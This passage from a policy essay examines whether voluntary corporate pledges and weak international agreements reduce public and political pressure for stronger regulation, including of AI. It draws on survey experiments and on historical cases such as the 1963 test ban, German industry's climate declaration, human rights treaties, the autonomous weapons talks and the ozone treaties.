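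In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's advertised pledges on plastic waste. Some also learned that the company supported a bottle bill, a law requiring a refundable deposit on plastic bottles, while others learned that it opposed one. Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone. The pledges made the company seem more moral and more credible, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. Nor did they make the company noticeably better at persuading people for or against it.

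Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids for their second experiment because opinion seemed more likely to shift on that topic. Fewer people have fixed views about it, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, along with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. The researchers then measured support for a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban and a labelling rule. Support was about 3 points out of 100 higher among these participants than among people who had not read about Walmart, and about 5 points higher than the same participants' support before reading. The 3-point difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person, and Kim and colleagues consider it too small to matter in practice.

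This small change may be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, which makes a law seem more achievable, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which makes a law seem less necessary, and people who thought that tended to support regulation less. The evidence for this account is weaker than for the overall effect, because the researchers could randomise what people read but not what they believed. If the account is right, a company that makes a pledge while openly fighting a law should produce more crowding out than Walmart did, because its pledge would not persuade anyone that it accepts regulation.

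Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' experiment in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The largest of six estimated effects is usually larger than the true effect, so anyone who repeats that experiment should expect a smaller one. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since Malhotra and colleagues replicated the neonicotinoid effect in 2018 with new participants. Corporate environmental promises may also have become so common that people already assumed companies were making them, and one more told them little. Kim and colleagues asked participants about such beliefs for this reason.

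The dispute concerns only the public. Kim and colleagues did not survey activists or officials, and they point out that their results are limited evidence on whether voluntary efforts help a firm lobby regulators or divert campaigners from seeking a law. The findings on activists and officials therefore rest on one research team's work, but nobody has overturned them.

Company announcements can also increase public support for regulation, an effect known as crowding in. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found this in two studies of support for laws requiring practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free egg production, although the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation they considered is that a company's announcement alerts people to an issue that needs regulating.

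Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies had already chosen to do, whereas most of the laws that Malhotra and colleagues tested went much further than the promises. Both results could be right if a pledge raises support for turning it into law but lowers support for anything stricter. A promise to test AI models before release, for example, might help a bill that requires testing and hurt one that requires a regulator's approval. None of these experiments compared support for both kinds of law after the same pledge.

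### The feeling of having made progress

Climate researchers have studied whether people want less from government when they think about what individuals can do. This research concerns changes in household behaviour rather than pledges, but the suspected mechanism is the same belief that the problem is being dealt with.

Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. A randomly chosen group completed a checklist of what they had done to save energy since the shutdown of the Fukushima nuclear plant. After this reminder of past actions, they were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The effect was larger among people who had done more, though such people may differ in other ways. Those who completed the checklist also seemed to consider individual action more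 important relative to regulation, and energy and the environment less important as issues. If people see the issues as less important, that could hurt a campaign more than losing support for one tax, because it would weaken the case for every policy on the subject.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other studies that found similar effects. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that support for a carbon tax can fall when people are also offered a nudge, a measure that steers their choices without forcing them. One proposed reason is that the nudge gives people false hope of a quick and effective solution. This is probably the closest climate parallel to an AI pledge, since people compare a cheap policy with a costly one.

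In 2023, Hagmann and colleagues published five experiments covering climate, personal finance and health. People who had read about individual solutions later proposed more individual solutions, gave individuals more responsibility and rated government measures as less effective. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown also found crowding out, and linked individual action to less worry and urgency.

But the effect can disappear or reverse. Sparkman, Attari and Weber found that recalling past environmental actions at first reduced support for a carbon tax. When participants also reflected on how those actions fitted their values, the reduction disappeared and even became an increase. So people can take the same memory as proof that they have done enough or that they are the kind of person who cares. Carrico and colleagues found that people who had cut down on red meat for environmental reasons were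 just as likely as others to donate to an environmental organisation, and became more concerned about the climate.

Ghasemi and colleagues then looked for crowding out in two very different countries. In their first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. One group saw eight individual measures and two government measures, another saw the reverse, and a third saw five of each. The second experiment, with about 620 members of the Australian public, was a stronger test. One group saw only individual measures, another only government measures, and a third took a science quiz. Every measure concerned energy, because the researchers expected people to treat an individual step as a substitute for a law mainly when both addressed the same issue.

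They found no crowding out in either country. Participants still supported government policies, considered them more effective than individual ones, and saw little conflict between the two. However, each group had only about 100 people in the first experiment and 200 in the second. By the usual rule of thumb, groups of 200 can reliably detect differences only down to a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. An effect as small as Walmart's would normally have been missed, so the study is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

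*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) is the climate study closest to real politics. It took place in Switzerland shortly before a referendum on a climate law. Some participants were offered the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, and the study then measured how participants intended to vote and how much they donated to political causes. The offer did not reduce support for the law, and if anything increased it slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The Swiss result deserves extra weight because the law was real, a campaign was under way, and donating costs money. However, the study tested the effect of a private investment, rather than a public promise by the companies that the law would restrict.

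### What surveys about AI can tell us

There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests whether an AI pledge reduces support for regulation. Such an experiment could, for instance, describe the 2023 White House commitments to a randomly chosen group of participants and compare their support for a binding law with that of the other participants. Existing surveys cover related questions.

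Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

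Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred proposals from governments to those from firms, but only by about 3 points. Participants in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

The gap between those two figures is relevant to displacement. If the effects add up, as the tests by Lundgren and Tallberg suggest they roughly do, people would choose a safety scheme written by companies about nine points more often than an innovation scheme written by a government. They care more about what a rule is for than about who writes it, so a company pledge that sounds protective starts with some goodwill. But the experiment did not cover whether anyone could enforce the rules, which is the main difference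 between a pledge and a law.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether good news about AI makes people less keen to regulate it. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses a lot of energy, or to read nothing. The messages came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from -100 to 100, support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies fell by 4.2 points with the positive messages, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Of the positive messages, only the journalist's had a significant effect, a fall of 6 points. These results are weaker than the abstract suggests, since it reports that the positive messages lowered support for regulation. The negative messages raised support by 5.4 points.

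These effects look even smaller on the 0-to-100 scale that Malhotra and colleagues used, at about 2 points down and 3 points up. Yet the messages changed people's beliefs considerably. On the original scale, positive messages made people 20.5 points more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, and negative ones made them 29.4 points less optimistic. Support for regulation therefore changed by only about one point for every five-point change in belief. If pledges work the same way, a company could convince people that its models are much safer and still weaken their support for a law only slightly.

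A pledge may also need to make AI seem less dangerous before it can reduce support for strict rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses American survey data from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of regulation. For stronger rules, this link was no longer significant after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore reduce support for stronger rules mainly by making AI seem less risky, although a correlation cannot prove this. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI in general.

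Americans seem to have little of that trust to begin with. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of the respondents, 43 per cent thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, 9 per cent mainly to protect the public, and 15 per cent for both reasons equally, while 33 per cent were unsure or did not know enough. In the same poll, 89 per cent wanted independent reviews before companies deploy their most powerful systems, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky one.

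Such suspicion should make an AI pledge less reassuring than the hypothetical promises about tuna and plastic, which participants had to assume companies would keep. The third who were unsure are the most likely to believe a publicly signed pledge, but they may also be the least likely to hear about it.

When a poll makes people choose between voluntary and compulsory measures, they prefer the compulsory ones by wide margins. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred required reviews of AI to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 per cent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so its wording calls for some caution. A forced choice is also a poor guide to whether pledges reduce support for laws, because someone can prefer a law to a pledge and still feel less need for the law once the pledge exists.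 The institute's voters also preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 to 21 per cent. A moderate law might therefore satisfy many people who would not accept a pledge alone.

### From an answer to political pressure

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people are told. Support fell by 9 to 21 points among activists and officials who were told of a unanimous promise and had to assume that companies would keep it. When Kim and colleagues gave members of the public a similar scenario, support fell by less than 2 points or not at all. Descriptions of real efforts by single companies had no significant effect or raised support by about 3 points. AI pledges are real, disputed and made by companies that many people distrust, so they would most likely shift public opinion by a few points, but the experiments don't show whether support would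 rise or fall.

Even a large effect would leave AI regulation popular. In the 2016 round, a unanimous promise reduced the share of officials who favoured a law by 11 percentage points. If a pledge had the same effect on public support for letting the government block a risky AI system, that support would fall from 80 to 69 per cent. This drop would do little to ease the pressure on a legislature that had already ignored 80 per cent support. A shift of that size among legislators would matter more, because it could decide a close vote.

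Polls and experiments mostly measure what people will agree to when asked, whereas political pressure depends on what they do unprompted. An Audubon member who reads about an industry's promise may still tick "support" but skip the next rally, and a survey would record no change. Research by Sisco and others, cited by Ghasemi and colleagues, found a similar gap when Covid-19 arrived, as public and media attention to climate change fell while concern about it stayed the same. An experiment that measures only support could therefore miss most of a pledge's effect. The Swiss study is valuable partly because it measured donations, and it found no drop in them.

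Surveys can also exaggerate the effect of a pledge on support for regulation. Participants give their opinion moments after reading about the pledge, without hearing from anyone who thinks it is worthless. Outside a survey, many people never learn of the pledge, others forget it, and critics attack it. None of these experiments followed people over the months in which a campaign for a law gains or loses strength.

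The finding about breadth may matter more for AI than for packaging or eggs. Thousands of companies make food and drink, so a unanimous promise is hard to obtain. Only a handful develop frontier AI, and a government can negotiate with all its leading domestic developers together. If the result for officials carries over, an accord they all sign would reduce the demand for a law considerably more than one missing a single prominent developer, even if both accords required very little. Supporters of a law could still cite developers in other countries as holdouts, although a national law would not necessarily bind those developers either.

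## After which agreements did pressure for stronger rules fall?

A campaign for a law can last for decades, far longer than any survey experiment, so its outcome can only be learned from the historical record. Writers who suspect displacement tend to cite the same episodes: the nuclear test ban of 1963, environmental pledges by industry, the United Nations talks on forests, human rights treaties, and the negotiations on autonomous weapons. In all of them, people asked for a strict rule and got something weaker. It is harder to establish whether the weaker agreement then reduced demand for the strict rule, and in one case demand grew.

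### The test ban of 1963

By the late 1950s, radioactive strontium-90 from nuclear tests was turning up in American wheat and milk, and scientists warned of leukaemia and genetic damage. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) led a campaign to end testing, and many of its supporters saw a test ban as a first step towards ending the arms race. In late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to keep the testing moratorium then in effect, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984).

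From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. They could not settle how many inspections to allow, which mattered because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The treaty they signed in August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permitting them underground. Its preamble promised more talks on ending all tests.

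The reaction was euphoric. Even I. F. Stone, a sceptical left-wing journalist, wrote that "Peace has broken out". The movement then shrank quickly. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The first poll was taken four years before the treaty, so some of the fall may have come before it.

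A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still not entered into force because it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 600 tests through 1963 and 1,446 from 1964 through 1996. All but 69 of the later tests were underground, and those 69 were carried out by France and China, which had not signed the 1963 treaty.

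Critics often go further and say that testing increased after the treaty. The sociologist Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that the number of tests rose after ratification, and Boyer notes that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Both are right, but the earlier period includes most of a moratorium that lasted from November 1958 to September 1961. The table uses counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* and lists the moratorium's two full years separately.

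| Average tests per year | United States | Soviet Union | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 55 | 25 | 86 |
| 1959–60 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1961–63 | 51 | 46 | 100 |
| 1964–68 | 46 | 15 | 67 |

After the treaty, Soviet testing fell by two thirds from its 1961–63 level and American testing by a tenth. The United States had already moved most of its testing underground, with 100 underground tests across 1962 and 1963. The treaty therefore barely reduced American testing, but there is little sign that it led to more tests.

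The treaty did help to entrench the American testing programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, supported it on four conditions, the first of which was an aggressive programme of permitted tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes these "Safeguards" as key to winning the Senate's approval. The government secured a limited ban partly by committing itself to the testing that campaigners wanted to end. This kind of bargain can obstruct a stricter rule even if it doesn't reassure the public.

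### What else could have emptied the movement?

The Vietnam War is the obvious alternative explanation for the movement's decline. In 1969, Gallup asked Americans to name the two or three most important problems facing the country, and 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam while 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969.

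The movement's decline, however, began before the major American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had noticed the public's changed mood in January 1964, and the Student Peace Union collapsed a few months later. Vietnam was already drawing in some activists, including a student group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about the war. But the war explains the movement's failure to recover much better than it explains the first year of decline.

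The end of visible fallout differs from the other explanations because the treaty itself caused it. Parents had feared fallout in milk, and that fear lost its basis once the superpowers moved their tests underground. Boyer describes how the remaining danger came to seem remote and abstract. The public stopped pressing the health question because it had largely got what it wanted. The campaign against the arms race then lost the people who had joined mainly because of fallout, although the number of weapons kept growing. An AI rule that dealt with the harms people see most often, such as faked videos, could divide a coalition in the same way.

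The treaty also changed what some campaigners believed. Shortly after it was announced, Students for a Democratic Society, soon to be the leading organisation of the American student left, published a manifesto that cited the agreement as evidence that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. The students then turned to other ways the United States used its power abroad. This is the best evidence for displacement among activists, since the manifesto gives the agreement as a reason for worrying less. But the students had other reasons to move on. They disliked SANE, which had excluded communists and relied on famous sponsors, and they found the civil rights movement more inspiring. When they began organising in poor neighbourhoods, they learned that residents cared more about garbage collection than about missiles.

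Outside the United States, the decline came later. About 200,000 people joined anti-nuclear Easter marches in 13 countries in 1962, according to *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013). In 1964, the first Easter after the treaty, half a million marched in 20 countries. Average turnout per country rose from about 15,000 to 25,000, which suggests that the treaty did not immediately reduce protest. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the eventual decline partly to exhaustion after a decade of campaigning, and also to the treaty and the thaw in the Cold War.

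That thaw had started to make war less likely, so people had some reason to be less afraid. Meyer argues that such movements decline when political institutions seem able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. He rejects the idea that the public simply gets tired, and so differs from Anthony Downs's account of the issue-attention cycle. In Meyer's view, arms control protected the arms race from its opponents because governments could tell them that negotiations were under way.

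The treaty probably reduced the pressure for a complete ban, but it is much less likely to have prevented one. The dispute over inspections had prevented agreement during five years of talks, when the movement was at its strongest, and the Joint Chiefs had demanded a lot in return for accepting even a partial ban. The treaty may have caused some delay. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued in 1970 that the talks on limiting missiles, which had only recently begun, could and should have started in 1963.

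### A climate pledge and a shelved tax

In Germany, industry almost explicitly offered a pledge in exchange for avoiding a law. In December 1994, a few months before an international climate conference in Berlin, the government threatened industry with a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. The following March, 15 industry associations declared that they would cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 per cent between 1987 and 2005. *Germany*, the European Environment Agency's case study of the declaration, lists preventing the ordinance and the tax as industry's main reasons for joining.

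The text required very little. It included no monitoring or penalties, and total emissions could rise if output grew fast enough. Any reduction would satisfy a promise of "up to" 20 per cent, which is why Böhringer and Frondel, in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, call the target no more than symbolic. The associations had also chosen a base year that let them count past progress. Cement makers used 3,510 kilojoules of energy per kilogram in 1987 and promised to reach 2,800 by 2005. When they made the promise, they were already at about 3,000, more than two thirds of the way to the target. In other industries, some of the progress came from closing and refurbishing old East German plants after unification.

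Research institutes and environmental groups attacked the declaration, and a year later industry replaced it. The 1996 version moved the base year to 1990, brought in an independent institute to check the figures and added four associations. Twelve associations offered targets for total emissions or energy use. The new version was still undemanding. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that industry had met most of its 2005 commitments in 1994 and 1995, before signing.

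The tax remained shelved until the government changed. In 1999 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced an ecological tax on energy, with much lower rates for manufacturers. According to the IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, industry promised deeper cuts the next year, and in return the government agreed to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the tax. During the original negotiations some associations had worried that they would end up with both an agreement and a tax, and eventually they did. The declaration seems to have delayed a tax by about four years and may have helped them get gentler treatment afterwards.

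The tax might have failed in 1995 anyway. Germany had already raised taxes to pay for unification, and the government did not want to burden industry further. A tax across the European Union needed unanimous support, which it never had. The government may have threatened a tax mainly to obtain a pledge without a fight, in which case the declaration displaced a bargaining threat rather than a law that was about to pass. But Böhringer and Rutherford report that voluntary agreements led several industrial countries to suspend carbon tax plans and other measures, so the sequence in Germany was probably more than a coincidence.

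A pledge can also redirect a campaign without ending it. Much of the German critics' published criticism concerned monitoring, base years and total targets, and industry gave way on several of these points. Each concession improved the declaration but also made it easier for the government to defend as an alternative to a tax.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster, partly to forestall regulation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. It found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that membership did not speed up their improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, *Does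 Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that members' plants increased their pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. In those years the association did not require independent checks, and a company could keep benefiting from the label while doing little to earn it. The companies with the worst records had the most to gain from sharing the good reputation of cleaner ones.

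These results concern pollution and don't prove that the programme displaced regulation, though they are often cited as if they did. The legislative record is mixed. In 1986, after the disaster but before the American programme began, Congress required plants to report their toxic releases to the public. King and Lenox relied on those reports, so they needed a binding law to check the voluntary programme. In 1990, two years into Responsible Care, Congress required plants handling dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents, so the industry's promise had not satisfied legislators.

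A more plausible case of displacement followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Jon Corzine proposed a bill that would have let the government make chemical plants consider safer chemicals and processes. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The industry's association, which had just added a security code to Responsible Care, lobbied hard against the bill and presented its own code as the better approach. The bill never reached a floor vote. In 2006, Congress gave the government power over chemical plant security but barred officials from requiring any particular security measure. The code gave the bill's opponents an alternative to point to, but they also had money, allies in the Senate and, from 2003, a Republican majority there, so this sequence of events doesn't show how much the code contributed.

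### A forum in place of a forest treaty

Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States and other rich countries called for a treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that it would interfere with their right to use their own resources. The summit instead adopted a statement of principles whose title begins "Non-legally binding". Talks continued until 2000, when governments created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which was open to all UN members but could not make binding rules. Governments also agreed to consider within five years whether to develop a legal framework. They could not agree on one, and in 2007 they adopted another non-binding text.

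In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argued that governments that did not want a forest treaty created a forum because they felt obliged to be seen cooperating on a global environmental problem. Ending the talks with nothing would have been embarrassing, so they set up a body that could discuss forests indefinitely but do little about them.

Dimitrov later widened the idea in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020). He defines an *empty institution* as one that governments deliberately deprive of the capacity to make or carry out policy. Governments can use it to hide the failure of negotiations and to pre-empt real governance by relieving the pressure for it. The definition depends on design rather than results, so an agency with real powers is not empty just because it performs badly. A forum may be empty despite lively meetings if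 its founders denied it any powers, which an observer can often check by reading the mandate as soon as the forum is set up.

Dimitrov's argument is persuasive about motives but weaker on whether the Forum reduced demand for a forest treaty, because that demand was already falling. In 1997, three years before the Forum existed, many environmental groups signed a declaration against a forest convention because they feared that governments would write a weak one and use it to legitimise logging. Some had turned to certification schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which labels wood from well-managed forests. The United States had gone from championing a treaty to opposing one. With so many governments opposed and so many campaigners suspicious, the treaty would probably have failed even without the Forum.

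The label can also be premature. Dimitrov's other examples include the Copenhagen Accord, the thin agreement that ended the 2009 climate summit, but the 2015 Paris Agreement adopted parts of its approach. Governments may become willing to do more than they were when they wrote a mandate.

### Do human rights treaties take the pressure off?

Human rights treaties, unlike the other cases, allow a statistical comparison of many countries over many years. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared treaty ratification with the records of 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than similar countries that had not, and in some of her analyses they behaved worse.

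Hathaway's explanation closely resembles displacement. By ratifying a treaty, a government declares its commitment to human rights, and it risks little by doing so because monitoring is weak. Other governments and campaigners may then ease their pressure for real change, so a repressive government can ratify instead of reforming. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found a partly similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). In their data on 153 countries from 1976 to 1999, ratification did not lead governments to treat citizens better, and sometimes went with worse treatment. But countries with more links to international campaigning organisations did improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggested that although the promises were empty, the treaties gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to.

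Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied to Hathaway in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003). They objected that ratification is one step in a long process that may begin years earlier, as a government prepares to join, and continue long afterwards in courts and ministries. A comparison built around the date of ratification could miss most of the effect. They also pointed out that a government that joins a treaty may become more open to scrutiny, so observers record more abuses even if it commits fewer.

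Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) addressed another problem, that governments choose whether to ratify, by trying to account for their reasons. It found that treaties improved some practices, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies seldom need the treaty, and people in harsh dictatorships can't safely use it. In the countries between, citizens can cite it in court and organise around it, so a formal promise strengthens domestic pressure, the reverse of what Hathaway proposed.

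Simmons and Richard Nielsen also tested whether governments gain anything abroad by ratifying. *Rewards for Ratification* (2015) looked for increases in aid, new economic agreements and public praise, and found little sign of them. This counts against the pressure-relief theory, though not decisively, because a government might escape some criticism without winning any praise.

The most damaging reply concerned the measurements. Most scholars had rated countries by coding the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, published in 2014, Christopher Fariss argued that the people who write these reports had become stricter. They had more information, looked in more places and counted more kinds of mistreatment as abuse. If a country's police behaved identically in 1980 and 2000, the later report would list more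 abuses, and a scholar would give the country a worse score. Since many countries ratified treaties between those dates, respect for human rights would seem to have declined after ratification.

Fariss built a statistical model in which the reporting standard could change, and anchored it with records of mass killings and other events that scholars had coded with a more constant standard. He estimated that respect for human rights had improved and that countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture did better than others, which reversed the earlier result. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov have since disputed how much the standard changed. Even so, the original finding is no longer firm evidence that empty promises make repression worse.

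None of this research measured the pressure on governments before and after they ratified. Hathaway inferred from governments' bad conduct that the pressure had eased, much as Edelman inferred from people's silence that they had been reassured. The problem that Fariss found may recur with AI. If an agreement leads companies and journalists to look harder for incidents, more will be recorded, and critics may conclude that the agreement has failed when it has begun to work.

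### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2013 an international campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has demanded a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty used to restrict particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm, among other things, that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they do not prohibit any weapon.

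The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to settle whether treaty negotiations would begin. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

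The conference ended on 21 November by giving a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to work on this instrument. States will decide later whether it should be binding, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay the prohibitions it wants.

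Demand for a treaty has not fallen during these years, and few people have been persuaded by the guiding principles or the talks that the problem is under control. Human Rights Watch counted 30 governments in favour of a ban in 2020, the year after the principles. At the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second category is looser, so the figures exaggerate the growth. The Red Cross and the UN renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026.

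The Geneva talks may have displaced action elsewhere. States that want a treaty could negotiate one without Russia and the United States, as other governments did with landmines in the 1990s. But while the talks continue, these states have a reason to wait, because a treaty that includes the countries with the most advanced weapons remains possible. The new mandate gives them that reason until the end of 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now look outside the convention. If many of the 98 do so, the delay will have ended, but if they return to Geneva and wait for the experts, there will be stronger evidence that the talks are displacing action, even though their support for a treaty may be as high as ever.

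Opposition from powerful states could explain the whole record, even if the agreements did nothing to reduce pressure for stronger rules. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Because decisions require consensus, their opposition is enough to explain the vague principles of 2019 and the vague mandate of 2026. Both countries could also stay out of a treaty made elsewhere, so some governments might have kept negotiating in Geneva even without the guiding principles.

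### Why these cases cannot give a rate

In these episodes, people who could block a strict rule usually helped to write the weaker one. The Joint Chiefs set conditions for the test ban, German industry chose its own targets, and Russia removed the word "negotiate". Several of the agreements also postponed the hard question, which gave moderate supporters a reason to wait. Legal force made less difference than one might expect, since the test ban was a binding treaty and the movement for a complete ban still declined.

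Demand for stronger rules changed differently in each case. Public concern faded after the test ban. German critics kept up their criticism and won a better pledge in 1996, though the tax remained shelved. Many forest campaigners had given up on a treaty before governments created the Forum, while support for a treaty on autonomous weapons rose during the diplomatic talks. Looking only for a missing law would miss these differences.

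A list like this doesn't show that weak agreements usually displace strong ones. Writers chose most of these cases because the strong rule was late or never came. Suppose that governments and companies had made 100 weak agreements since 1945. Whether demand for stricter rules fell after 20 of them or after 80, a historian of displacement could write the same book about 20 cases in which it fell.

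To estimate how often pressure for stronger rules falls after a weak agreement, researchers would have to list weak agreements regardless of what followed, and compare them with similar issues on which nobody reached an agreement. The list would have to include the early ozone agreements, which led to much stronger rules.

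## When did a weak agreement lead to a stronger one?

Defenders of weak agreements usually cite the ozone treaties. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention that set no limits, and thirty months later they signed a protocol that required them to halve production of CFCs. Defenders also cite the landmine ban and the Paris Agreement on climate change, although the weak agreement played a different part in each. As with displacement, the test is how much of the later rule would have come without the weaker agreement.

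### Ozone: a convention with no cuts

Negotiators had been drafting a protocol on CFCs alongside the Vienna Convention but could not finish it. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* describes doubts at the time about the science and the technology. The convention therefore committed its members to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no binding cuts.

The same conference adopted a separate resolution on CFCs. The text is on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website. In it, the conference asked the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to bring the negotiators back together without waiting for the convention to take effect, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls, and authorised another conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". It also urged countries to control their own emissions until then.

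UNEP's staff kept to this plan. According to UNEP's record, its committee of ozone scientists had met three times in a year by the December 1986 negotiating session and had summarised its assessments for the negotiators. In April 1987, scientists met in Würzburg to run different atmospheric models on the same scenarios, which were based on the draft protocol, and compare the results. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September.

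The convention's own institutions can't have done much to produce the protocol, because the convention entered into force only in 1988, after the protocol had been signed, and its members first met in April 1989 (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2018). The resolution mattered more, because it gave an existing organisation a mandate and a target date.

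UNEP's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on the Ozone Treaties* (1995) summarises a workshop held ten years later, where two participants gave the convention itself more credit. Mostafa Tolba, who had headed UNEP during the negotiations, said the convention had increased research, which then sped up the talks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that without the scientific attention it attracted, the world would have learned of the danger too late. Both were judging their own work, and the most alarming discovery did not depend on the convention. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer, using measurements that went back to the 1950s.

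Industry's position had changed too. Benedick recalled that an American trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had announced before the protocol negotiations began that it would accept international regulation. Companies had worked on substitutes for CFCs before the treaties, so the treaties were not the only reason substitutes became available. But Benedick argued that the protocol made further research worth paying for, because producers now knew that their CFC sales would fall.

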